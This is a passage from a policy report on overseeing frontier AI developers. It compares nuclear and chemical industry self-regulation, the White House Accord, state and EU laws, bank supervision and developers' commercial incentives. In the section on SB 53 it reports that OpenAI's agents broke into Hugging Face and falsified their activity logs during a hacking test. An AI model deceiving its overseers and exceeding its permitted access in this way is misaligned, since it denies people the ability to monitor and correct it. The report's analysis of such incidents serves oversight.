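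The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two in 1990. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators were gaining experience.

INPO's secrecy helps plant staff speak openly, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well INPO works. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO's reports from a campaign group. Ten years later, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten a hole through nearly the whole thickness of the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed it in time.

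### Chemical companies without sanctions

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care, first in Canada and from 1988 in the United States, where the Chemical Manufacturers Association made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. At first they assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. The association is not known to have expelled anyone in the programme's first decade for breaking the codes.

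Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care improved faster than other companies in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions that about 3,600 American plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business.

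Members did not improve faster than non-members, and King and Lenox found some evidence that they improved more slowly. Companies with dirtier plants were also more likely to belong, as one would expect if they had the most to gain from the group's reputation. Because companies chose whether to join, the study can't fully separate the programme's effect from other differences between members and non-members.

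Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), that Responsible Care raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they found that it cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. One possible reason is that an explosion is expensive for the company that causes it, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A programme without sanctions may help companies do what already serves their interests.

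During the 2000s the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began to require outside certification of members' management systems and to publish some data on their performance. This addressed the weakness King and Lenox had identified, though a certified system for managing risk doesn't guarantee lower emissions.

### Which differences mattered?

| Feature | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
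|---|---|---|
| Members | Every nuclear utility | A minority of chemical companies |
| Who checks | INPO's inspectors and staff from other utilities | Each company itself |
| Who sees the results | The other chief executives | Mainly the company and its trade association |
| Cost of a bad result | Embarrassment, higher premiums | Very little |
| Regulator behind it | Can close a plant | Enforces environmental law, but not the codes |
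| Competition between members | Weak | Strong |

Two cases can't show how much each of these features contributed, because the cases differ in all of them at once. Inspections might have accounted for most of INPO's effect, or they might have achieved little without the NRC. The outcomes aren't comparable either, because one set of figures counts reactor shutdowns and the other measures pollution. We could learn more from an industry with inspections but no strong regulator, or the reverse.

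The last row matters a lot for AI. In the 1980s most American utilities were regional monopolies that could usually pass reasonable safety costs on to their customers. They could let another utility's engineers into a plant without losing any business. OpenAI would take a much greater risk by letting Anthropic's engineers watch a training run.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. xAI was then the most obvious large American developer missing from the group. The Forum exists to support safety research, identify good practices and help its members share information with one another and with governments.

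The Forum mostly publishes technical reports, on subjects such as testing models for biological risks and using outside assessors. It also helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. Stelling and colleagues' scores for safety frameworks suggest that typical developers could improve a great deal by copying their peers, so shared guidance of this kind is useful. But the Forum doesn't inspect its members, rate them or penalise them.

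In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This agreement is the part of the Forum's work most like INPO. Yet nothing public suggests that OpenAI used it to tell Anthropic about the warning signs OpenAI saw in May 2026. Davis-Besse's operators had no such channel in 1977, but a channel helps only if a company recognises a warning sign and is willing to share it.

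Rivals can cooperate quickly when none of them has to give up a product launch. By early December 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and two other companies had jointly urged a rapid move to encryption that can resist quantum computers, according to thezvi in *AI #197*. Their cooperation is encouraging, but it isn't good evidence that they would enforce a rule against one another.

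### Four layers of control

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which dates from 29 September 2026. Nvidia mainly makes the chips that developers use. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

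Under the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company commits to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
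- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer is broader than many existing promises because it covers training as well as release. The fourth probably requires more of Meta, Google and xAI than of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose boards already have safety committees.

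The companies also promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. thezvi, in *AI #188*, takes this as permission for the labs to agree on safety standards. The president's approval does make a federal antitrust case less likely while the current administration is in office, but it doesn't change the Sherman Act, and competitors or customers could still sue. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that government officials had known of it and tacitly approved.

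### What the Accord leaves open

The Accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", contains no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, and doesn't require the companies to publish anything. As the National Law Review points out, it also doesn't define what makes an auditor independent, what the auditor must test, who must see the results, or what the board committee must do about a serious problem.

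Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how a developer could use this freedom. The developer could hire a firm that had helped design its safeguards, agree on a narrow scope that left out the main risks, and receive a favourable report. A more careful company could pay for a demanding audit, and both would have kept the same promise. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments, so she would benefit from stricter requirements, but the gap is real. A careless member could exploit it, since customers may not know which kind of audit a company has had.

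In October a White House task force on AI adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days to advise on how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report on three areas of risk, including the control of models, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December it met the signatories and agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives them as follows:

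| Date | What the companies should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team, hired an outside auditor and announced a process for putting the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for internal controls in place; "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance |

So after two months, the signatories had mainly produced a timetable. OpenAI had gone further by bringing in embedded assessors.

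Dates are still an improvement, because anyone can ask in January whether Meta or xAI has hired an auditor. But a company could meet the first deadline by hiring a lenient auditor. The task force's 120 days run out in mid-February, about two weeks after the second deadline. Unless the government extends the task force's work or gives the job to somebody else, no official body may be left to follow up on a company that misses the second deadline.

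### Closer to the chemical industry than to nuclear power

Neither AI arrangement has INPO's main features. The Frontier Model Forum shares information, as INPO does, but has no inspectors. The Accord includes outside checks, which Responsible Care lacked at first, but each company hires its own checker, and the results go to its own board. Nobody has to tell Google's chief executive if xAI's safeguards fail an audit, so the Accord doesn't give executives the information they would need to apply the peer pressure that Rees describes. A bad audit doesn't automatically raise a company's insurance premiums, and no regulator backs the Accord as the NRC backs INPO.

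The signatories could fix part of this themselves by having one set of auditors apply the same tests to all of them and present the ratings at the regular meetings. The auditors could do this without revealing trade secrets, and safety ratings contain little of the information about prices and output that most worries competition authorities. But a chief executive in a fierce race might care less about what other chief executives think than the head of a regional monopoly did.

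Another weakness is that developers can choose which pledges to sign. In November 2026 ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. It commits them to some independent testing, early warnings and shutting systems down when things go wrong. The Accord doesn't mention shutdowns. Google and Meta had not signed the Paris call, and it isn't clear how anyone would enforce it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

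The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would come closer to INPO. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to start it by early 2027. 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that it would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out what developers' earlier safety promises require, and certify auditors. Certifying auditors would fill one of the Accord's largest gaps. The working group had not yet decided whether the new body should also test models itself.

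The three companies took FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, as their model. Most brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA by law, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. The companies had wanted federal oversight too, but Stan reports that a draft executive order won too little support inside the administration. Without federal oversight, they would set standards as FINRA does but lack the legal authority to enforce them.

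They would also have to decide who must take part. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, are not expected to face the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry worry instead that the founders could write standards that keep smaller rivals out, much as the steel companies did with plastic conduit. The new body could reduce that danger by giving outsiders votes on its standards. Bringing in a large company that refuses to join would be harder. As long as Meta can release a model without the tests, the three founders will lose customers to it whenever they wait for their own models to be tested.

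## What can a public regulator do that the other bodies cannot?

A public regulator can make Meta test its models without Meta's consent. If the law allows, it can bind every developer at once, compel them to hand over information, and punish those that refuse. No other oversight body has all three powers. A governing board can demand any document, but only from its own company. If OpenAI withholds records from an outside assessor, the assessor can say so in its report, whereas the EU AI Office can fine a developer that withholds documents the office has demanded.

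A public regulator can bind every developer, so a careless company can't escape the rules by refusing to join, as it could with a coordinating body. The regulator's powers work best together, because one that can't punish companies may not get the information it demands.

### How bank supervisors escalate

Bank supervisors have used escalation ladders for decades. The American one looks roughly like this:

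- Examiners describe a problem in writing and set a deadline for fixing it.
- Supervisors lower the bank's confidential rating, which can stop it from buying other companies.
- The bank signs a private agreement to make specific changes.
- Supervisors issue a public order or a fine.
- They limit the bank's growth or remove its executives.
- The authorities close the bank.

Most problems never get beyond the first few steps of enforcement. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that a regulator can be mild most of the time if companies know it has severe sanctions in reserve.

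Suppose an AI regulator writes to a developer asking it to fix the monitoring of its agents. In this invented example, the fix would delay a model and cost $200 million, and the regulator's harshest sanction, a ban on larger training runs, would cost the developer $2 billion. If the developer cares only about money, it will make the fix only if it thinks the chance of a ban is above 10 percent. At 5 percent, ignoring the letter would cost it $100 million on average, which is less than the cost of the fix. At 20 percent, ignoring the letter would cost $400 million on average, so the developer would make the fix.

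Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors saw many of the problems but did not force the bank to fix them quickly enough. They were still drafting a private agreement when the bank collapsed.

A sanction can also be so severe that nobody believes the regulator will use it. Closing a large bank hurts its customers, and withdrawing an AI model would hurt the hospitals and banks that use it every day. Sanctions just short of closure are therefore especially useful. In 2018, after Wells Fargo had opened millions of accounts without customers' consent, the Federal Reserve barred it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. Customers kept their accounts, but the limit stayed in place until the bank improved its controls, which took more than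 seven years. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer keep selling its current models but forbid it to train a larger one until it fixed a serious fault.

### Credit Suisse: many warnings, few consequences

By its own count, the Swiss financial supervisor, FINMA, carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that needed action, 113 of which it rated as high or critical risks. Over the same years the bank went through a series of scandals, including a loss of about $5.5 billion when the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021. Customers withdrew more than 100 billion francs in late 2022, and in March 2023 the Swiss government arranged an emergency sale of the bank to UBS.

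FINMA said afterwards that it had gone to the limits of its powers, and it asked for the power to fine banks. It could already bar managers from the industry and withdraw the bank's licence. In December 2024, a parliamentary inquiry put most of the blame on the bank's managers but found FINMA's supervision only partly effective. It also criticised a 2017 decision to relax capital requirements for the group's parent bank.

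Both explanations are probably right. FINMA's available sanctions had a gap between reprimands, which the bank could tolerate, and revoking its licence, which would have endangered the Swiss economy. But FINMA could have acted more forcefully against senior managers without closing the bank. A wider range of sanctions would have helped only if FINMA had been more willing to use them.

### The 737 MAX: checking by the manufacturer

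The FAA lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. By late 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made this software much more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not fully understand the change.

In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. An FAA analysis then estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and in March 2019 a second one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

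The FAA had practical reasons to delegate work to Boeing. The agency's acting head told the Senate that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion, and Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the agency. But those engineers worked for a company that was racing to compete with Airbus, and the FAA had kept too little of the work to notice when an important assumption changed. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf and forbade manufacturers to interfere with their work.

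The FAA at least wrote the standards that Boeing's employees applied. American state laws on frontier AI let developers write the standards too.

### Five laws compared

California enacted the first of these state laws, *Senate Bill No. 53*, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report the most serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since copied most of it. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers operate the same models everywhere.

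California's second law, SB 813, covers the people who check developers. The European Union's AI Act is much broader than any of the state laws, but this table includes only its rules on general-purpose models, which the AI Office supervises. "Operations" are the calculations used to train a model.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | California SB 813 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
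| Purpose | Protect health, safety and basic rights while supporting innovation | Make catastrophic risks and safety practices more transparent | Identify competent independent verifiers | Transparency, with a dedicated state office | Transparency, with independent audits |
| Start | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | Criteria due by January 2028 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
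| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models; stricter duties usually above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Auditors that seek designation | Largely as in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| What they must report | Technical documents on request; serious incidents for the riskiest models | Framework, report on each new model, risks of internal use; critical incidents within 15 days | Verifiers' methods and changes in funding, yearly | Much as in SB 53, plus owners; incidents within 72 hours | Much as in SB 53, plus owners and audit results; incidents within 72 hours |
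| Outside audit required | No | No | No | No | Yes, yearly |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | None for developers; verifiers can lose their designation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Power to stop a model | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Enforcement by December 2026 | No known fine or withdrawal | No known penalty | Not yet operating | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |

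The details on coverage and reporting come from the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The signed act also phases in audits from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Only the EU law gives a regulator real powers to escalate. The Commission can start with a conversation, then demand documents, test the model, and finally order the developer to withdraw it. It can fine a developer that refuses to comply at any of the formal steps.

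The AI Office's powers have limits. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, and the Act mostly excludes models that a company uses only internally. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the system also depends on unfinished technical standards. Nobody knows yet whether the Commission would order a leading American developer to withdraw its main product.

The state laws provide no enforcement step between publication and a lawsuit by the attorney general. New York and Illinois will require large developers to file a disclosure statement, which somewhat resembles a licence, but the penalty for operating without one is only $1,000 a day. That is trivial for a large developer, and even the larger fines are small compared with a leading developer's revenue.

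The weak penalties are partly a political choice. In 2024 California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and would have tied penalties to the cost of computing. According to ZwillGen, SB 53 dropped all three. Illinois now requires the audits, but not the shutdown capability.

### Would SB 53 have caught the Hugging Face attack?

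SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but it isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the attack. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing public suggests that the attack came close to causing such harm.

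The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their activity logs during a test of hacking skills, so they may well have met the first two conditions. Competent lawyers could disagree about whether they also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

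If the attack qualified as a reportable incident, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering it to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. OpenAI recognised its agents' role on 20 July, so the deadline would have been 4 August. Under Illinois's 72-hour limit, it would have been 23 July. Neither deadline would have prevented the attack, because the staff who saw the warning signs in May and June did not recognise them as serious. A duty to report near misses, such as agents reaching the internet without permission, would have been more useful.

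The public may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. Developers can more easily be frank when their reports are confidential, but the public then has a harder time judging how the state responds.

SB 53 covers some risks that the EU's rules mostly miss, because it requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another "reasonable schedule". The law makes the commitments in a developer's framework enforceable, but does little to stop the developer from weakening them, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

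### Audits and the people who perform them

Illinois is the first American state to require annual outside audits of large developers. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment must not depend on the result.

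But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform, so a lenient auditor can expect to be hired again the next year. The audit also mainly covers whether the developer complied with the law and followed its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

California's SB 813 could fix part of this problem. The chaptered text requires a state agency to develop, by January 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must also set procedures for suspending or terminating a designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest or careless work. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors.

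*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents SB 813 as a response to a federal government that is "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety. The response is modest because developers don't have to hire the verifiers that California designates. The law gives them a small incentive to do so, since a court may consider an audit that meets the law's standards when someone sues over harm from a model. If Illinois accepted only California's designated verifiers, the two states' laws would be much stronger together than either is alone.

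### What the federal government can do

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that directs officials to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026).

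Participation is voluntary, and the order says it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the president cancelled the signing of an earlier version in May because he feared it could reduce America's lead over China. Like the agencies with combined mandates, the officials carrying out the order must promote the industry as well as guard against its risks.

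The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a smaller role in this than its experience might suggest. It had already agreed with several leading developers in May to test their models before release. Under the order, however, the NSA's director makes the main decision, and the centre's parent agency is only one of those that other officials consult. The centre can't require a developer to fix a dangerous weakness that it finds.

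Officials showed companies the testing framework at the White House on 4 August and decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of its contents, citing people familiar with the process. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define which abilities are state-of-the-art or which risks count. Models that anyone can download appear to be exempt. During the review, the developer's staff would reportedly have limited access to the model, which could reduce the risks of internal use.

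The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, but it could still publish who decides, which models are covered and what happens when a model fails. A coalition of 28 groups led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the president for roughly these disclosures. Its members range from the progressive Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. The coalition warns that a framework known only to the largest companies could encourage regulatory capture and put smaller developers at a disadvantage.

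Other critics disagree about the remedy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objects to rules that are both secret and voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, fears that the scheme will become a licensing system in practice.

Even without a licensing law, the government can stop a model by using its general power over exports. In June it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic worked with officials to strengthen security before the models became available again. This is probably the clearest public case of an overseer making a frontier developer reverse a commercial decision.

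It is also a worrying precedent. Earlier that month, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute had warned that the NSA director's discretion could let the government punish companies it was in conflict with. He named Anthropic, which was in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract. The security improvements suggest that officials had a real concern, but without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a company on better terms with the White House would have been treated the same way.

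Congress could replace this arrangement. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian federal framework. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argues that a civilian agency's work is easier to see and question than that of the national security services. A separate House draft would require outside audits and incident reports, but would also suspend state laws on model development for three years. By December 2026 there was no sign that either chamber had passed the FRONTIER Act. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

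### Using general law

Governments can also use laws that are not specific to AI. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection and competition law, is investigating several leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters in September.

Neither California's lawsuit against OpenAI nor the FTC's inquiry has established that a company broke the law. OpenAI can contest California's allegations, and the suit is too recent to have gone to trial. The FTC's inquiry is at an even earlier stage, since the agency can investigate without accusing anyone and may close the matter without bringing a case.

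Both are still important tests of how far a government can get without a new AI law. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents and can act against unfair or deceptive practices. If a developer told customers that it monitored all its agents, knowing that it didn't, the FTC could treat this as deception without deciding how much monitoring is enough. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated it.

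General law is limited because it mostly deals with past conduct. If a developer has made no promises and harmed nobody, a consumer protection agency has few grounds to act, even if the developer's next model is very dangerous.

### Can a regulator know enough and act in time?

Regulators struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, because developers pay far more and let them work on the newest systems. When the European Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, who would also handle research policy and support for industry, while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has nearly 3,000. Losing a single expert can matter, as when Paul Christiano withdrew from the US government's model evaluations to join OpenAI's board.

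A regulator can be less skilled than the developer, though, as long as it knows enough to ask good questions and recognise bad answers. It can make the developer supply the analysis. Britain's AI Security Institute had hired more than 100 technical staff by 2025, so governments can attract experts if they try hard enough. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of supervision, which could pay for more staff without an annual budget fight. The 737 MAX case suggests that a regulator that delegates most of the checking needs at least enough experts of its own to notice when the design changes.

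The nuclear regulator also stations at least two inspectors at every plant. They see daily work that a visiting team would miss, and the plant's owner can't send them home. A public inspector inside each frontier developer would have the important advantage of staying longer than OpenAI's embedded assessors, whose contracts last for weeks or months.

The objection that public regulators are slow is harder to answer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, and models changed greatly in between. Illinois's emergency agency, which oversees the state's new law, doesn't have to publish its first report with suggested updates until January 2029.

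A regulator that already has emergency powers can act faster than a legislature. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, and the US government restricted Anthropic's models without waiting for Congress. So it makes sense for legislatures to set the powers and procedures in law and let a regulator update the technical thresholds. New York has partly done this by giving its new office the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

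### Whom will the regulator serve?

Elected politicians can weaken a regulator or turn it against their opponents. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety within hours of taking office. A government might also overlook a danger at a company it sees as essential to competing with China.

Published criteria and appeals to a court make this kind of abuse more difficult. Having several regulators also helps. China, the European Union and many other governments grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did, so passengers there did not depend on one agency's judgement. California, New York, Illinois and the EU could provide similar protection if the federal government lost interest in AI safety, unless Congress suspends the state laws. Having several regulators creates some duplication, but the states have kept it fairly low by copying one another's definitions.

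The last main objection is regulatory capture. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, and it passed the state's House unanimously. A critic could reasonably suspect that the companies wanted a weak law to prevent a stronger one, or a complicated law that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

The second suspicion fits the Illinois law poorly, because most of the law's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The first is more plausible, given the small fines. But the law also requires annual audits that neither company had to undergo before, and careful developers have a legitimate reason to want competitors to follow the same rules. So the two companies' support alone proves little. How they behave when the state writes the detailed guidance, or when an audit first goes badly, will be better evidence.

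AI regulators could copy two inexpensive defences against capture from older regulators. The nuclear regulator moves its resident inspectors to another plant after seven years at most, and senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. These rules make inspectors and examiners less likely to go easy on friends or a future employer, though they do not prevent capture when politicians want leniency.

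## How far do commercial incentives limit every structure?

Boards, trusts, panels, assessors and even regulators with strong legal powers all have to make a company do things that cost it money, and commercial pressure can weaken any of them. That pressure has four main sources: the shares that investors and employees hold, the computing power a developer has promised to pay for, the fear of falling behind rivals, and the overseers' own dependence on the company. A company can at least partly reduce three of these through its own design, but it can't control what its rivals do.

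### Four routes

Shareholders in a developer lose money if a delay lowers the share price. This gave OpenAI's employees a reason to demand Altman's return in 2023. It also gives Anthropic's founders a reason to release models quickly, and their extra votes protect them from outside investors but don't remove this incentive. A company can keep the incentive out of safety decisions by giving those decisions to people who own no shares, as long as shareholders can't easily overrule them. It could also let employees sell shares on fixed dates over several years, so that no single launch determines what their shares are worth.

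Investors may mind a short delay less than one might expect. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The company's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This doesn't mean that investors liked the delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed some of it in its prospectus, and Amodei also wrote that Claude was helping the company replace outside software with its own. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell on the software news.

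Computing contracts create commercial pressure years before anyone knows whether a model will be safe. Anthropic has promised minimum payments of about $417 billion, mostly for equipment, data centres and cloud services, and warns that it can meet them only if its revenue grows (Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments*). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) includes more contracts and puts the total at roughly $800 billion. It estimates that the five largest will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $46 billion a year. Most of its customers pay for what they use, so they can leave at short notice, but Anthropic would still have to pay its suppliers.

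A board that signs such contracts has in effect promised that the company will keep selling better models. One remedy would be to require the safety committee, or trustees without shares, to approve any large contract. They could insist on a right to postpone deliveries or resell unused capacity, and on enough cash to survive a long delay. Anthropic's cash position seems fairly safe for now. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the share sale at $131 billion, which would pay for those five deals for about 15 months, ignoring all other costs. A training delay may bring in some money at first, because Anthropic has more demand than it can serve and could in principle sell the spare capacity.

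Overseers depend on the company for information, access, fees and sometimes their next job. Payment from a common pool, fixed terms and a legal right to records would remove much of this dependence. METR takes no fee, but when it reviewed how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* gives a more mundane explanation for evaluators' limited access: even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to hide, and full access is expensive and annoying.

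No company's structure can remove its fear of rivals. A board with independent directors, plenty of cash and perfect information can still conclude that a delay would lose customers to a less careful company. Only a law or an agreement with real penalties that binds the rivals too can change that.

### When waiting pays

Suppose a developer thinks only about money. It should delay a model when the expected penalty, liability and lost trust from releasing it now exceed the cost of delay:

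(chance of a fine × fine) + (chance of an accident × (liability + lost trust)) > cost of delay

Fines are small relative to revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*, or about $90 million a day. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which equals about 16 minutes of that revenue.

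The European Union can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue in the preceding year. That is about 11 days of that year's revenue, but fewer days of current revenue if the company is growing. Anthropic's revenue was $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 and, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If quarterly revenue never fell in between, the total for 2025 was less than about $10.6 billion. The largest possible fine would then be less than $320 million, or about three and a half days of revenue in the first half of 2026. Media reports put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, and at that rate the fine would equal less than two days of revenue.

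A company that delays a new model still makes sales, because customers can keep using its old models. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by a fifth, or $18 million a day. A six-week delay would then reduce revenue by $756 million. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 66 cents of each dollar after the costs of serving and finding customers, so the delay would cost it about $500 million.

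The remaining figures are invented. The company thinks that if it skips six more weeks of testing, there is a 2 percent chance of an accident that would cost it $5 billion in liability and $10 billion in lost trust. The testing would remove this risk. If the company skips it, it also expects a 50 percent chance of each fine that applies.

| What the company expects | Cost of releasing now | Cost of waiting | Choice |
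|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent chance of an accident; California's fine | $300.5 million | $500 million | Release |
| The same, plus an EU fine of $320 million | About $460 million | $500 million | Release |
| Both fines, but a 4 percent chance of an accident | About $760 million | $500 million | Delay |
| The same, but waiting also loses customers worth $400 million to a rival | About $760 million | $900 million | Release |

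California's fine has almost no effect on the company's decision. The company's estimate of the risk matters much more, so an assessor with no power to stop the model could still change the decision by convincing the directors that the chance of an accident was 4 percent rather than 2. But in the last row, a faster rival cancels the assessor's influence.

The power to stop sales is also much stronger than the power to fine. A nine-day suspension of all the company's sales would cost it more than the six-week wait. So the EU's power to order a model's withdrawal may matter more than its fines, even though an order would cover only part of the company's market.

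The rule counts harm only if the company has to pay for it. A company can't lose more than it owns, so in this calculation an accident that kills a million people may be no worse than one that only bankrupts the company. The probabilities are guesses, and the people making them usually want to launch. The rule also treats the company as a single decision-maker, although an engineer with shares and a committee member without any might choose differently. It leaves out anyone who would delay a dangerous model at a loss because they thought it was right.

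### A promise that became expensive

Anthropic once promised to pause development of a model if it couldn't provide adequate safeguards. It dropped this promise in February 2026 when it rewrote its safety framework. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

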